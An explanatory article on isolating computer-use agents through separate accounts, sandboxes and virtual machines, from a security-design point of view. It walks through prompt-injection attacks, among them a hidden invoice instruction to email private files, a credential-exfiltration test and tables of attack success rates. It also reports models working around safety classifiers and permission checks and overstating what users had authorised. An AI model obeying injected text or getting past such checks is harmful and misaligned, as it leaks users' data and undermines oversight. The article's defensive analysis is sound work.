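# Running computer-use agents under a separate user account or in a virtual machine

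## What does it mean for an agent to act as the user, as another account, or on another machine?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary programs by reading the screen and producing clicks and keystrokes. It can fill in a web form, copy figures into a spreadsheet or send an email, and it is useful for software that can't be automated any other way. The agent can run as the user, with access to all the user's files and signed-in websites. It can also have its own account on the same computer, or work on another machine, either a simulated one (a virtual machine) or one in a data centre. This choice determines what the agent can access when something goes wrong and how much of the user's work it can do.

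### From a screenshot to a click

An AI model controls a computer only through a separate program, which carries out the actions the model requests. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes this as a loop. The developer's program sends the model a task, and the model replies with one or more actions, such as taking a screenshot, left-clicking at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, or typing some text. The program carries out the actions in order and returns the results, including any new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model replies without requesting an action. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's guide of the same name divide the work the same way.

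A computer-use agent consists of a model that usually runs on a company's servers and a program that moves the mouse on a particular computer. The permissions on that computer apply to the program, not the model.

### Whose click it is

A principal is an identity, such as a user account, to which an operating system can grant permissions and attribute actions. For example, if an office PC has accounts for Maria and Tom, each account is a principal, and Windows gives each a unique security identifier.

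When Maria logs on, Windows creates an access token, an object that records her account's identity and privileges. (In web services, an "access token" is instead a credential that a program presents to a service.) Every process that runs on her behalf has a copy of the token, according to Microsoft's *Access tokens*. If Maria starts a spreadsheet program, its token identifies her account.

Files and folders have an access control list (ACL) that specifies which principals may read, write or run them. Maria's spreadsheet might have an entry giving Maria read and write access and no entry for Tom. Microsoft's *Interaction between threads and securable objects* describes how Windows checks the list when a program tries to open such a file. Windows looks for entries that match the identifiers in the program's token, which cover the user and the user's groups. It stops when the entries have granted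 or denied the request, or when there are no more entries. Permissions add up, so a program can get read access from a group's entry and write access from the user's own.

That comparison does not depend on who or what decided to open the file. If the agent's program runs under Maria's account, its token identifies Maria, so the file opens.

When an agent clicks "Delete" in a file manager, the file manager sends Windows a request to delete the file, using its own token. If Maria started the file manager, the request is made as Maria. An agent that controls the mouse on her desktop can therefore control every program she has open there.

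Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* gives an example in which a coding agent runs in the user's session and Windows can tag its processes and tokens, so that an administrator can later tell the agent's work from the developer's. These tags are for attribution, and restricting the agent's access to particular files or networks requires separate filters and containers, which Microsoft also lists.

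### Desktops, sign-ins and machines

An account determines which files a program may open, but two programs under different accounts can still share a screen. A Windows session is a separate logged-on environment with its own desktop, windows, clipboard and input. Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Sessions* compares having several sessions to being logged on to an office computer and a home computer at once. If Tom logs on remotely while Maria is working, his clicks affect only his own desktop.

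Signing in to a website is separate from logging on to Windows. Websites rely on signed-in state, meaning the cookies, keys and stored credentials that let a program act on a service without logging in again. For example, Maria's browser keeps a cookie from her mail provider, so her inbox opens without a password. Any program that can use that browser, or copy a working cookie out of it, can act as Maria on the mail service. An agent with its own Windows account normally starts without her cookies, which protects her mailbox but also prevents the agent from reading her mail for her.

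Running the agent in a container or a virtual machine provides stronger separation. A container is an isolated set of processes that normally shares its host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. For example, Anthropic's reference setup for computer use runs a small Linux desktop with Firefox and an office suite inside one container.

A virtual machine (VM) is a complete guest computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs the guest and keeps it apart from the host, the real computer underneath. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, uses a VM with its own Linux kernel, filesystem and process table, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Only the folder the user selects and a Claude settings folder are shared from the host to the guest. Anthropic first ran the whole agent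 in the guest. It later moved the agent's control loop to the host, because a VM that failed to start left the product unusable, but kept code execution in the guest.

A container is usually a weaker boundary than a virtual machine because it shares the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can expose the host directly. An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel must still get through the hypervisor to reach the host.

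### Why an agent can turn on the person it works for

All of these mechanisms check a program's identity or location, but not the source of the instructions it follows. This leaves a computer-use agent open to prompt injection, because it regularly reads text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text placed in a page, file or message that an agent reads and then follows as if it were an instruction. For example, the news site The Record describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate for interview.

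Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds in content, even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company trains its models to resist such commands and runs classifiers that scan screenshots for suspicious text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that such measures can fix the underlying problem, because they try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none built in.

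The NCSC prefers to call the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler that had permission to write statistics into its own system directory. When a user named the billing file in that directory as the place for debugging output, the compiler's permission let it overwrite the billing records. An agent running as Maria is in the same position, because it acts with her authority and a stranger can choose the target through text the agent reads.

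The more permissions Maria's account has, the more the stranger gets. The stranger doesn't have to steal a password or break the access control list (ACL), because every request the agent makes is one Maria's account is allowed to make.

### Chance and blast radius

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Better training and filters make harmful actions less likely but don't eliminate them. Anthropic reports that roughly 0.1% of single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced, on a prompt-injection benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. When attackers could adapt and try 100 times, they succeeded around 5–6% of the time.

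An account or VM boundary limits how much damage an agent can do. The figures below are invented, and each row gives the chance that the agent obeys a hidden instruction during one run of a task.

| Invented example | Chance per run | Most it could cost | Ceiling on average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs as Maria | 1 in 1,000 | €200,000 | €200 |
| Agent account with one shared folder | 1 in 1,000 | €10,000 | €10 |
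| VM with copies of this month's invoices only | 1 in 1,000 | €1,000 | €1 |
| Agent runs as Maria, with a model half as likely to obey | 1 in 2,000 | €200,000 | €100 |

The last column is the chance multiplied by the worst case, which makes it a ceiling, since most failures would do less damage than the worst one. The chance is the same in the first three rows because the model reads the same invoice, with the same hidden line, wherever it runs. The risk also grows with repeated runs. If each run independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful attack, 250 runs in a year give the attacker about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once.

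The table simplifies real deployments. An agent that runs in a VM and never opens Maria's mailbox won't read the malicious emails in it, so restricting access can also lower the chance of an attack. But people's habits can increase the risk. Anthropic points out that a tight perimeter lets users relax their oversight, and it offers a ready-made container in which its coding agent can run without step-by-step approval. That may be a sensible trade, but if nobody is watching the agent, nobody can stop a bad action halfway. The small worst-case figures also hold only if the boundary holds and nobody gives the agent more access.

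### The invoice task

Microsoft, in *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)*, lists invoice processing among the jobs for its own computer-use tool. It makes a good test of the different arrangements, because a dull monthly chore turns out to need several sorts of authority. Suppose Maria asks an agent to do the following:

1. Download this month's invoices from two supplier websites, which takes a login at each.
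2. Collect the remaining invoices from her mailbox, which takes permission to read her mail.
3. Enter the totals in a spreadsheet in her Documents folder, which takes permission to read and change that file.
4. Email the spreadsheet to her accountant, which takes permission to send mail, preferably from an address the accountant recognises.

One of the invoices is malicious. Small, pale print at the foot of the page, where Maria is unlikely to look, contains instructions to attach other files from the computer and send them to a stranger's address.

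The attack works if the model follows the line, the agent can open the other files, and it has some way to send them. The task already gives it a way to send them. Maria asked the agent to email the accountant, so she can't forbid email altogether. Even an agent with access only to what the task requires could leak the spreadsheet and the invoices.

OpenAI found a similar attack in its own testing. Its automated attacker wrote an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

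### Four places to run it

Maria has four arrangements to choose from.

| Arrangement | Account the agent runs under | Desktop it works on | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running as the user | Maria's | Maria's | The PC's own |
| Agent account | A separate local account | Depends on the setup | The PC's own |
| Windows agent workspace | A separate account for the agent | Its own, in a separate Windows session | The PC's own |
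| VM or cloud machine | An account on the other machine | The other machine's | The other machine's |

Running an agent as the user takes the least setup. For example, agent mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser clicks and types in the user's own browser, with what *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls the same space, context and data. Nous Research's *Computer Use* describes an agent, Hermes, that controls the user's desktop in the background without moving the cursor. This is less annoying for the user, but it doesn't mean the agent has a separate account.

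With an agent account, Maria shares particular files with the agent much as she would with Tom. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) likens the agent to family members or coworkers who use the same device. The Windows agent workspace adds a separate session to the separate account. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the workspace as lighter than a full VM for common operations.

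A VM or cloud machine moves the work off Maria's Windows installation entirely. The machine's owner can also add egress control, which limits the network destinations and functions the environment may reach. In Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents, an agent checks out a cloud PC from a pool, does its task and returns the machine, which the service then resets (Marcussen, 2026, *Windows 365 for Agents*).

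Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a finer range of isolation options, which starts with limits around a single process in the user's own environment and includes a planned "micro-VM", a lightweight guest behind a hypervisor. The toolkit behind these options, Microsoft Execution Containers, was generally available on Windows 11 by November 2026, according to Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*.

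The arrangements also become harder to tell apart when Maria gives the agent a login. If an agent running on a cloud machine has her mailbox password, it still has no access to her PC, but her mail provider treats it as Maria. Anthropic's engineers leave open whether an agent should be a separate principal or an extension of the user that inherits the user's permissions, and they suspect the answer will be a blend.

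## What can happen when an agent runs as the user?

The desktop products from OpenAI and Anthropic run the agent as the user. Both companies add their own checks between the model and the user's programs, mostly by asking the user which programs the agent may control. These checks prevent some accidents, but the programs the agent controls still run with all of the user's permissions.

### The products and where they run

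OpenAI first added computer use to Codex, its coding agent, on the Mac in April 2026. The feature reached Windows at the end of May, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*. Users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland got it in June, according to Windows Report's *Codex App Users in Europe Get Computer Use, Memories, Chrome Extension*. The Codex app has since become the new ChatGPT desktop app, as OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* explains, so computer use is no longer only for programmers.

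On a Mac, Codex can work in the background while the user does something else. But on Windows it takes over the pointer on the active desktop, so the user has to stop working in that session, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use*.

Anthropic's desktop app offers computer use on macOS and Windows, both in Claude Code, its coding agent, and in Cowork. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes a beta that is available to individual subscribers on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans but not to Team and Enterprise customers. Cowork normally runs code in a virtual machine, but computer use bypasses the VM because the programs it clicks on are on the user's desktop. GitHub (2026) released a similar feature for its Copilot agent in October, as a public preview on macOS and Windows.

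### Permission to see and permission to click

On a Mac, the user has to grant the agent's app two system permissions. Screen Recording lets the app see the screen, and Accessibility lets it click, type and scroll. OpenAI treats these as separate from its own app approvals, which determine which programs Codex may use. Anthropic's *Desktop application* lists no equivalent step for Windows, where turning on a toggle completes the setup. Any limits on the agent after that depend on Anthropic's own prompts.

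The first time Claude needs a program, the user sees a prompt and can allow the program for the session or refuse it. Approvals expire after 30 minutes in coding sessions that start through Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone. The prompt also shows how much control Claude will get, which Anthropic fixes by type of program:

| Level of control | What Claude can do | Programs |
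|---|---|---|
| View only | See the program in screenshots | Browsers, trading platforms |
| Click only | Click and scroll, but not type | Terminals, code editors |
| Full control | Click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts | Everything else |

In Cowork, Anthropic goes further and blocks investment and cryptocurrency apps by default.

Although the screen-control feature may only look at Maria's browser, Claude can still act on her signed-in websites if she installs the Claude in Chrome extension, which shares her login state. Anthropic intends the browser limit to push web tasks towards this extension because it is a better tool for them.

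Anyone who can type commands in a terminal can start any program and read any file that the account allows. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the guide to the command-line version for the Mac, therefore warns that approving a terminal or code editor is "equivalent to shell access". It has similar warnings for Finder, which can read or write any file, and for System Settings. The user can still approve all of these apps. At the click-only level, the agent can't type in terminals or code editors, but it can still start a program by clicking a "Run" button in a code editor.

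OpenAI is stricter about terminals. Codex can't automate them at all, or automate itself, because either would offer a way around its security policies. It also can't log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. But OpenAI is looser about how long an approval lasts. The user can mark a program "Always allow" or turn on a setting for "any app". When Barry Collins turned on that setting for TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, ChatGPT could control Spotify, Adobe InDesign, Keynote and the Mac App Store.

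Some of Anthropic's smaller precautions target prompt injection. Claude Code hides other windows while Claude works and leaves its own terminal window out of screenshots, so text in that window can't feed back into the model. Pressing Esc from anywhere stops the agent, and Claude Code intercepts the key press so that an injected instruction can't use it to dismiss a dialog box.

### Working behind a locked screen

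Codex can also use a Mac while the screen is off and locked, and the user can send it tasks from a phone, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked*. The user has to turn this on, and Codex then installs an authorization plug-in, a component that takes part in unlocking the Mac.

When a task needs a program on a locked Mac, OpenAI's Codex checks that the request belongs to an active, trusted task. It then briefly unlocks the Mac and covers every display. If anyone touches the keyboard or pointer, Codex locks the Mac again and won't unlock it automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand. Other programs can't unlock the Mac this way.

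These safeguards protect Maria from a colleague who walks past her desk, but not from a malicious invoice, because the agent opens the invoice as part of a task she started. They also let her see less of what the agent does. OpenAI advises users to stay present for anything involving payments, accounts or credentials, which a user can't do after locking the Mac and leaving the building.

### What an approved app lets through

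Anthropic acknowledges that the main weakness of computer use is that it has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". A sandbox limits which files and network connections a process can use. Claude Code's sandbox covers the commands it runs but not its clicks.

App approval also applies to a whole program at a time. If Maria approves her mail program, the agent can open every message in it and write to any address. She can't approve only the messages from her suppliers.

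Programs also start other programs. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that clicks a link in an email, which opens Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening. The mail program opens the browser, and it runs as Maria, so the operating system allows it. For the same reason, the "denied" list doesn't fully protect a program. Claude can't click in that program, but may still affect it through another one.

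Websites can't tell the agent from the user either. OpenAI warns that sites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account. When the agent clicks "Buy" in Maria's browser, the web shop receives her cookie and the click, as it would if she had clicked herself.

Both companies offer a way to avoid this for tasks that don't need her identity. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app has its own state, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, and the one in Claude Code starts with none of the user's saved logins. Both browsers allow the user to sign in to sites, and the protection lasts only until the user does so. For sites where the user has already signed in, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* points to a Chrome plugin that works in the user's regular browser.

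Sharing an account can also expose the agent's records. ChatGPT has an optional Mac feature called Computer History, which builds memories of what the user has been doing and saves them as unencrypted text files. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI says other programs running under the same macOS account may be able to read these files. A malicious program that Maria installs by mistake could find a summary of her recent work.

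An agent can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking it. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that Codex had wiped files from some users' Macs. Codex was trying to define a temporary directory and instead deleted the home folder, where a Mac keeps the user's personal files. OpenAI's engineering lead for Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, called it "an honest mistake", according to TechFinitive. It only happened to people who had chosen the "full access" setting, which removes the approval step for commands and file edits. The failure was in file handling rather than screen control, but it shows why the account matters. Codex was running as the user, and macOS lets users delete their own files.

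### How carefully people approve

App approval depends on someone reading the prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew. It calls this approval fatigue and says it appeared within weeks of launch.

A careful user would approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were harmless, so the 93% figure doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Judging that would require the share of harmful requests that people approved, which Anthropic doesn't give. Anthropic did find that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They seem to watch the overall direction rather than each step, which only works if they can tell when the agent has gone off course.

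Collins had a milder version of the problem with ChatGPT. Even with "any app" switched on, by default it checked in before writing or editing files or opening programs, to what he calls "an almost irritating level". He still recommends leaving the prompts on.

Anthropic first reduced how often Claude Code asked for permission by adding an operating-system sandbox. Inside it, Claude Code could read files, write only inside the project folder and make no network connections by default. Most steps within those limits no longer needed approval, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. This doesn't work for computer use, because the sandbox limits only commands that Claude Code starts itself, whereas a click goes to a program that is already running with all of Maria's permissions.

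The second remedy was to have another model approve commands. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a classifier that blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" ones, where the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. If an agent issued 1,000 commands and 10 were overeager, the classifier would block about four harmless commands and let about two overeager ones through. That may well be better than a tired human would do, but two overeager commands can still do serious damage.

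An agent can also sometimes get around the permission prompts meant to control it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases during internal use in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Sometimes it overstated what the user had authorised, and very rarely it launched helper agents with the permission checks turned off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to do harm.

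### The stolen credentials test

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested what happens when the harmful instruction comes from the user. The researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a coworker's normal request for help running something. It included a prompt to paste into Claude Code, and the employee pasted it.

Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told Claude to read a file of credentials for Amazon's cloud service, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

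Anthropic's model-level defences mostly work by comparing the agent's actions with what the user wants. If Maria asks for a summary of an invoice and the agent starts emailing her tax return, the mismatch is a warning sign. In this test there was no mismatch, because the user's own message contained the instruction to send the credentials. The employee didn't understand what the prompt did, but a classifier has only the text to work from. Anthropic's engineers point out that a human contractor given the same script would have sent the credentials too.

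They conclude that only limits on the environment would have worked, either a block on the outgoing connection or a file boundary that kept the agent from reading the credentials. An agent running as the user has neither by default. The credentials file was in the employee's home folder, and the employee's account could read it.

The 96% success rate is for one well-written prompt, not for phishing in general. The test also used commands rather than mouse clicks. But a computer-use agent has the same weakness, because if Maria pastes in a stranger's instructions, the agent treats them as hers.

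### How often hidden instructions succeed

Attacks that use hidden text in a web page or document succeed much less often, and newer models resist them better. Published success rates vary enormously with the agent's task and the number of tries the attacker gets. The table below compares the Opus 4.7 figures from Anthropic's article on containment with results for other models. The browser figures for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic's tests, and the rest come from VentureBeat's coverage of the Opus 4.6 system card, The Decoder's report on Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

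| Claude model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser use, adaptive attacker | 8.0% with the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding in a constrained environment | 0% over 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
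| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, agent red teaming | About 0.1% on one attempt, 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

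The Opus 4.6 rows, from February 2026, are the most relevant to computer use. Attacks on the model never succeeded in the coding test, but on a graphical desktop about one in six succeeded on the first try. The constrained coding environment may explain part of the gap. Still, a good score in one setting doesn't guarantee one in another, so a buyer should ask for the computer-use score.

Those rows also suggest that the risk is uneven. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once in about 86% of cases after ten tries, but the measured figure was 78.6% after 200. So attacks probably succeed within a few tries in some situations and never succeed in others, and Maria can't tell from an average which kind her invoice task is.

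In the browser row for Opus 4.5, 1.4% is the share of all attacks that worked, with 100 attempts in each environment. The 57.1% is the share of environments where at least one attack worked, so comparing the two doesn't show how much safer browsers are. The three Gray Swan tests may also differ from one another.

Even so, models are getting better at resisting these attacks. Opus 5, from July 2026, resisted every attack in the 129 browser scenarios in its test, and in September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark for indirect injection. The Opus 5 result is excellent, but if the scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate for attacks could still be as high as about 2%. Real attackers will also write new attacks after seeing what failed.

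These are mostly Anthropic's figures for its own models, partly because Anthropic publishes more of them than its competitors do. In the Gray Swan test that included Opus 4.5, models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%. All of these models are now out of date.

### Why companies build it this way

The case for running an agent as the user is that the user's apps, logins, settings and half-finished documents are already in place, so nobody has to prepare a second computer. GitHub points to old software and programs that an agent can operate only through a graphical interface. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) presents an agent that operates the computer "alongside you" and uses the user's everyday apps.

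Anthropic argues that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, a company loses more by refusing to deploy them. This strengthens the case for using them if the company can cap the damage. Anthropic says its own developers are more productive with access that it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

That argument works better for agents in general than for agents that control the user's own screen. Anthropic treats screen control as a last resort. Claude first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack, then tries a browser, and only then controls the desktop, which is slower and more error-prone. There is also no cap on the damage when an agent controls the user's own screen. Anthropic tells users not to give Claude access to banking, healthcare or government apps through computer use, and strongly advises against using it to manage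 financial accounts or legal documents.

The benefits are real but uneven. Collins found that ChatGPT took two and a half minutes to create a blank A3 page in InDesign, longer than any competent person would take. It then produced a credible magazine cover in ten minutes, which he thought a human designer would struggle to do. He would allow "any app" for a specific job and switch it off afterwards, but would not turn on full access even on a computer with no personal data.

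That seems about right for a job like the magazine cover, where the agent worked in one program, on a new file, and read nothing written by a stranger. The invoice task meets none of these conditions.

### The invoice task on Maria's own desktop

Maria asks Claude to do her monthly invoices. The supplier websites work immediately because the Chrome extension uses her existing logins. She approves her mail and spreadsheet programs, which gives Claude full control of both. Claude collects the invoices, fills in the totals and starts an email to the accountant. Maria hasn't had to type any passwords, and no other arrangement would have been as easy to set up.

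Then the agent reads the malicious invoice. If the model ignores the hidden line, nothing happens, and with a recent model that is by far the most likely outcome. If it obeys, the next steps are simple:

1. The agent clicks the attachment button in the mail program.
2. The mail program shows a list of files, and since it runs as Maria, the list can include any folder she can open.
3. The agent selects some other files, such as contracts or a scan of her passport.
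4. It types the stranger's address and clicks "Send".

None of these steps needs a new app approval. Maria never approved Finder, but the agent can choose files from within the mail program. The access control list on each file allows the request, and her mail provider sees an ordinary message from her account.

Anthropic's scan for injected instructions could still catch the attack, and so could Maria if she is watching the screen. The ChatGPT app may also ask before taking a sensitive action. These checks are useful, but each depends on a model or a person noticing a problem in time.

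Maria can easily reduce the risk by closing programs the task doesn't need, approving apps for one session only, and telling the agent to leave the email as a draft so that she can check the address and attachments before sending it herself. Leaving a draft probably helps most, but it depends on the agent following her instruction rather than the one in the invoice. The agent also still has access to a browser with her logins in it, and could send a file to a stranger through a web form instead of by email.

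## How does a separate user account limit an agent?

When an agent has its own account, Windows checks its requests against the agent's identity instead of Maria's. The model is just as easy to fool and may still obey the hidden line in the invoice. But if it then tries to open the scan of Maria's passport, Windows finds no entry for the agent in the file's access control list and refuses the request.

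### What a second account blocks by default

Windows, macOS and Linux have long separated the accounts of people who share a computer. The same separation can limit an agent, but only if it runs under a standard account, because an administrator can override most of these limits.

On Windows, other standard accounts can't open Maria's profile folder, C:\Users\Maria, which holds her documents, downloads and browser data. On a Mac, they can't open her Documents, Desktop or Library folders, though they can read whatever she puts in her Public folder. On Linux, access varies by distribution. Ubuntu let every account read other people's home folders until version 21.04 in 2021.

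Saved passwords are also encrypted. Windows ties the keys for Maria's stored credentials to her logon, and a Mac's login keychain normally opens with her password. An agent that obtained a file of saved passwords would still have to decrypt it.

An agent running under another account can usually list the programs Maria is running, but it can't read their memory or shut them down. If the agent logs on separately, it also gets its own desktop and can't see or click on her windows. But Windows also lets Maria start a single program under another account without a separate desktop, and that program's window then appears on her own desktop.

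### What stays open

Two accounts on one PC still share a lot. A folder that Maria creates directly on the C: drive, such as C:\Invoices, is normally open to every account on the computer, and so is much of a second hard drive. People often keep work files in these places without thinking about who else can read them.

A separate account also leaves the network open. An agent in a standard account can browse the web, upload files and reach other devices in the office. It can also connect to services on the same PC. If Maria's accounting program keeps its records in a local database that doesn't require a password, the agent can query the database even though it can't open the database's files.

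Both accounts also share the same kernel. A kernel flaw can let a standard account take over the whole computer, which is the main reason to consider a virtual machine instead.

### Earlier systems that gave programs their own accounts

Android has used accounts to separate programs since its first version. It gives each app its own Linux user ID at installation, so the kernel treats two apps on one phone much like two people on one computer. A game can't open a banking app's private files because they belong to a different user. This works smoothly because app developers have written for it from the start, whereas developers of Windows programs have long assumed that a program can open any file its user can.

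Polaris, a research project at HP Labs, applied the idea to existing Windows XP programs without changing them. Its purpose was to limit viruses. When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris took three steps:

1. It copied the spreadsheet to a folder that a restricted account could use.
2. It started a synchroniser, which copied any changes back to the original.
3. It started Excel under the restricted account.

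A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that spreadsheet but couldn't read the user's other documents. To let the user open a second file, Polaris replaced Excel's "Open" dialog with its own, which could access all the user's files, and gave Excel only the one the user picked. Picking the file also granted Excel permission to use it, so there was no security prompt.

HP's developers had the restricted account work on a copy of the file instead of adding the account to the original's access control list. Programs such as Word create temporary files next to the document, so working on the original would have required write access to the whole folder. Copying also left no permissions to clean up, because the restricted account could no longer affect the original once the synchroniser stopped.

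About 25 people at HP tried the first release, starting in June 2005. Most barely noticed it, and one executive used it for several days before the developers mentioned that it was there. Some software didn't work, including many 3D games, and spreadsheets that linked to other spreadsheets caused trouble. The later beta still didn't restrict network access, so a virus could send the open document to anyone.

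*Aligning usability and security* (2006), a usability study of the same early release, reported less encouraging results. Participants still had trouble, especially with security decisions, and they knowingly gave up protection to finish their work faster. This probably fits with HP's experience, since Polaris worked well when opening a file was the only decision, and people did badly when they had to think about security separately. Users could also open any file with their full permissions from a right-click menu.

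Polaris treated a click in the "Open" dialog as proof of what the user wanted, but a computer-use agent does the clicking itself. If the agent could operate that dialog, a hidden instruction could make it pick the passport scan, and Polaris would share the file. Maria has to choose the files herself, either before the agent starts or in a window the agent can't reach.

### Why OpenAI built its own sandbox

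OpenAI's Codex runs its commands on Windows under separate accounts. In September 2025, according to Wiesen in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, and users could either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read a file, or turn on full access and approve nothing.

On macOS and Linux, Codex already had a compromise. It could read files almost anywhere, write only in the project folder and use the internet only with permission. Those systems include tools for enforcing such limits. OpenAI looked at three Windows features that might do the same and rejected them all:

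| Windows feature | How it works | Why OpenAI rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| AppContainer | Confines an app that declares in advance what it needs | Codex runs whatever shells, package managers and other tools a task calls for |
| Windows Sandbox | Provides a disposable lightweight VM with a fresh desktop | Codex needs the user's real project and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include the feature |
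| Integrity labels | Stop a "low" process from writing to a "medium" file, whatever the access control list allows | Codex could only write to a project folder labelled "low", and then every other low process could write there too |

AppContainer would suit a program with one narrow job. Windows Sandbox is a much stronger boundary, according to Wiesen, and runs a wider range of software, but it didn't suit Codex's work. An agent that only needs copies of a few invoices might work fine in Windows Sandbox.

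### The first design: one user, two checks

OpenAI's first version didn't use a separate account, because creating one takes administrator rights and OpenAI wanted to avoid asking for them. Instead, it used security identifiers (SIDs), which Windows gives to accounts and groups. Windows also accepts synthetic SIDs, which belong to no real user but can appear in an access control list. OpenAI created one called "sandbox-write" and gave it permission to write in the project folder.

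Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token, which carries the user's identity plus a short list of other SIDs. Windows allows a write only if both the user and at least one SID on the list have permission. OpenAI's list contained the SIDs for sandbox-write, the current logon session, and Everyone, a built-in group that covers all users.

The results on a programmer's PC would look like this:

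| Where the command tries to write | Does the user have permission? | Does a SID on the list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Yes | Yes, sandbox-write | Allowed |
| The user's Documents folder | Yes | No | Refused |
| A system folder | No | No | Refused |
| A shared folder that Everyone can change | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Allowed |

The last row is a gap in the protection. OpenAI's *Windows*, the Codex documentation for that system, says the sandbox can't fully protect folders that the Everyone group can write to, and suggests removing that permission. Codex searches for such folders and lists them in a warning, but it may miss some because in November 2025 OpenAI capped the search at two seconds and made it skip some directories.

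OpenAI also blocked writes to a few places inside the project, such as the .git folder, which holds the project's version history. Windows applied the extra check only to writes, so a command could still read everything the user could.

Network access was harder to restrict. Changing Windows Firewall normally requires administrator rights, so OpenAI instead changed the settings that programs check before they go online. It pointed web traffic at a dead address on the PC and placed fake versions of some remote-access tools so that they would run instead of the real ones. Many ordinary tools then failed to connect, as OpenAI intended. But the protection was "advisory", in Wiesen's word, since any program could ignore the settings and open a connection directly, as malicious code would.

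### Why the firewall needed another account

OpenAI decided that it needed the real firewall, even at the price of asking for administrator rights. But Windows Firewall couldn't single out the commands Codex was running:

- A rule can't match a SID on a token's restricted list. Sandbox-write could control access to files, but the firewall had no way to use it.
- A rule for the user would have matched the developer's own account and cut off the developer's browser and email as well.
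- A rule for a program was too broad. Blocking Python would have blocked it everywhere, including in work that had nothing to do with Codex.
- A rule for certain ports or addresses would have addressed the wrong problem, since OpenAI wanted to block all outgoing traffic from these commands and none from anything else.

The user rule had the right form, but the commands were running as the wrong user. OpenAI therefore gave them a separate principal.

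### The final design

Codex now creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. The firewall blocks outgoing traffic from the offline account but not from the online one. Codex uses the online account when the user's settings grant network access, according to *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026). So Codex controls a command's network access by choosing which account runs it.

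The whole process works as follows:

1. A setup program asks for administrator approval and creates the two accounts.
2. It encrypts their passwords with Windows' Data Protection API and stores them where the sandbox accounts can't read them.
3. It creates the firewall rules for the offline account, or checks them if they already exist.
4. When the model requests a command, the main program, codex.exe, uses a stored password to start a small program called the command runner under one of the two accounts. The main program itself keeps running as the user.
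5. The command runner makes a write-restricted version of its own token, with the same three kinds of SID as before.
6. It starts the command with that token. Any program the command starts is under the same limits.

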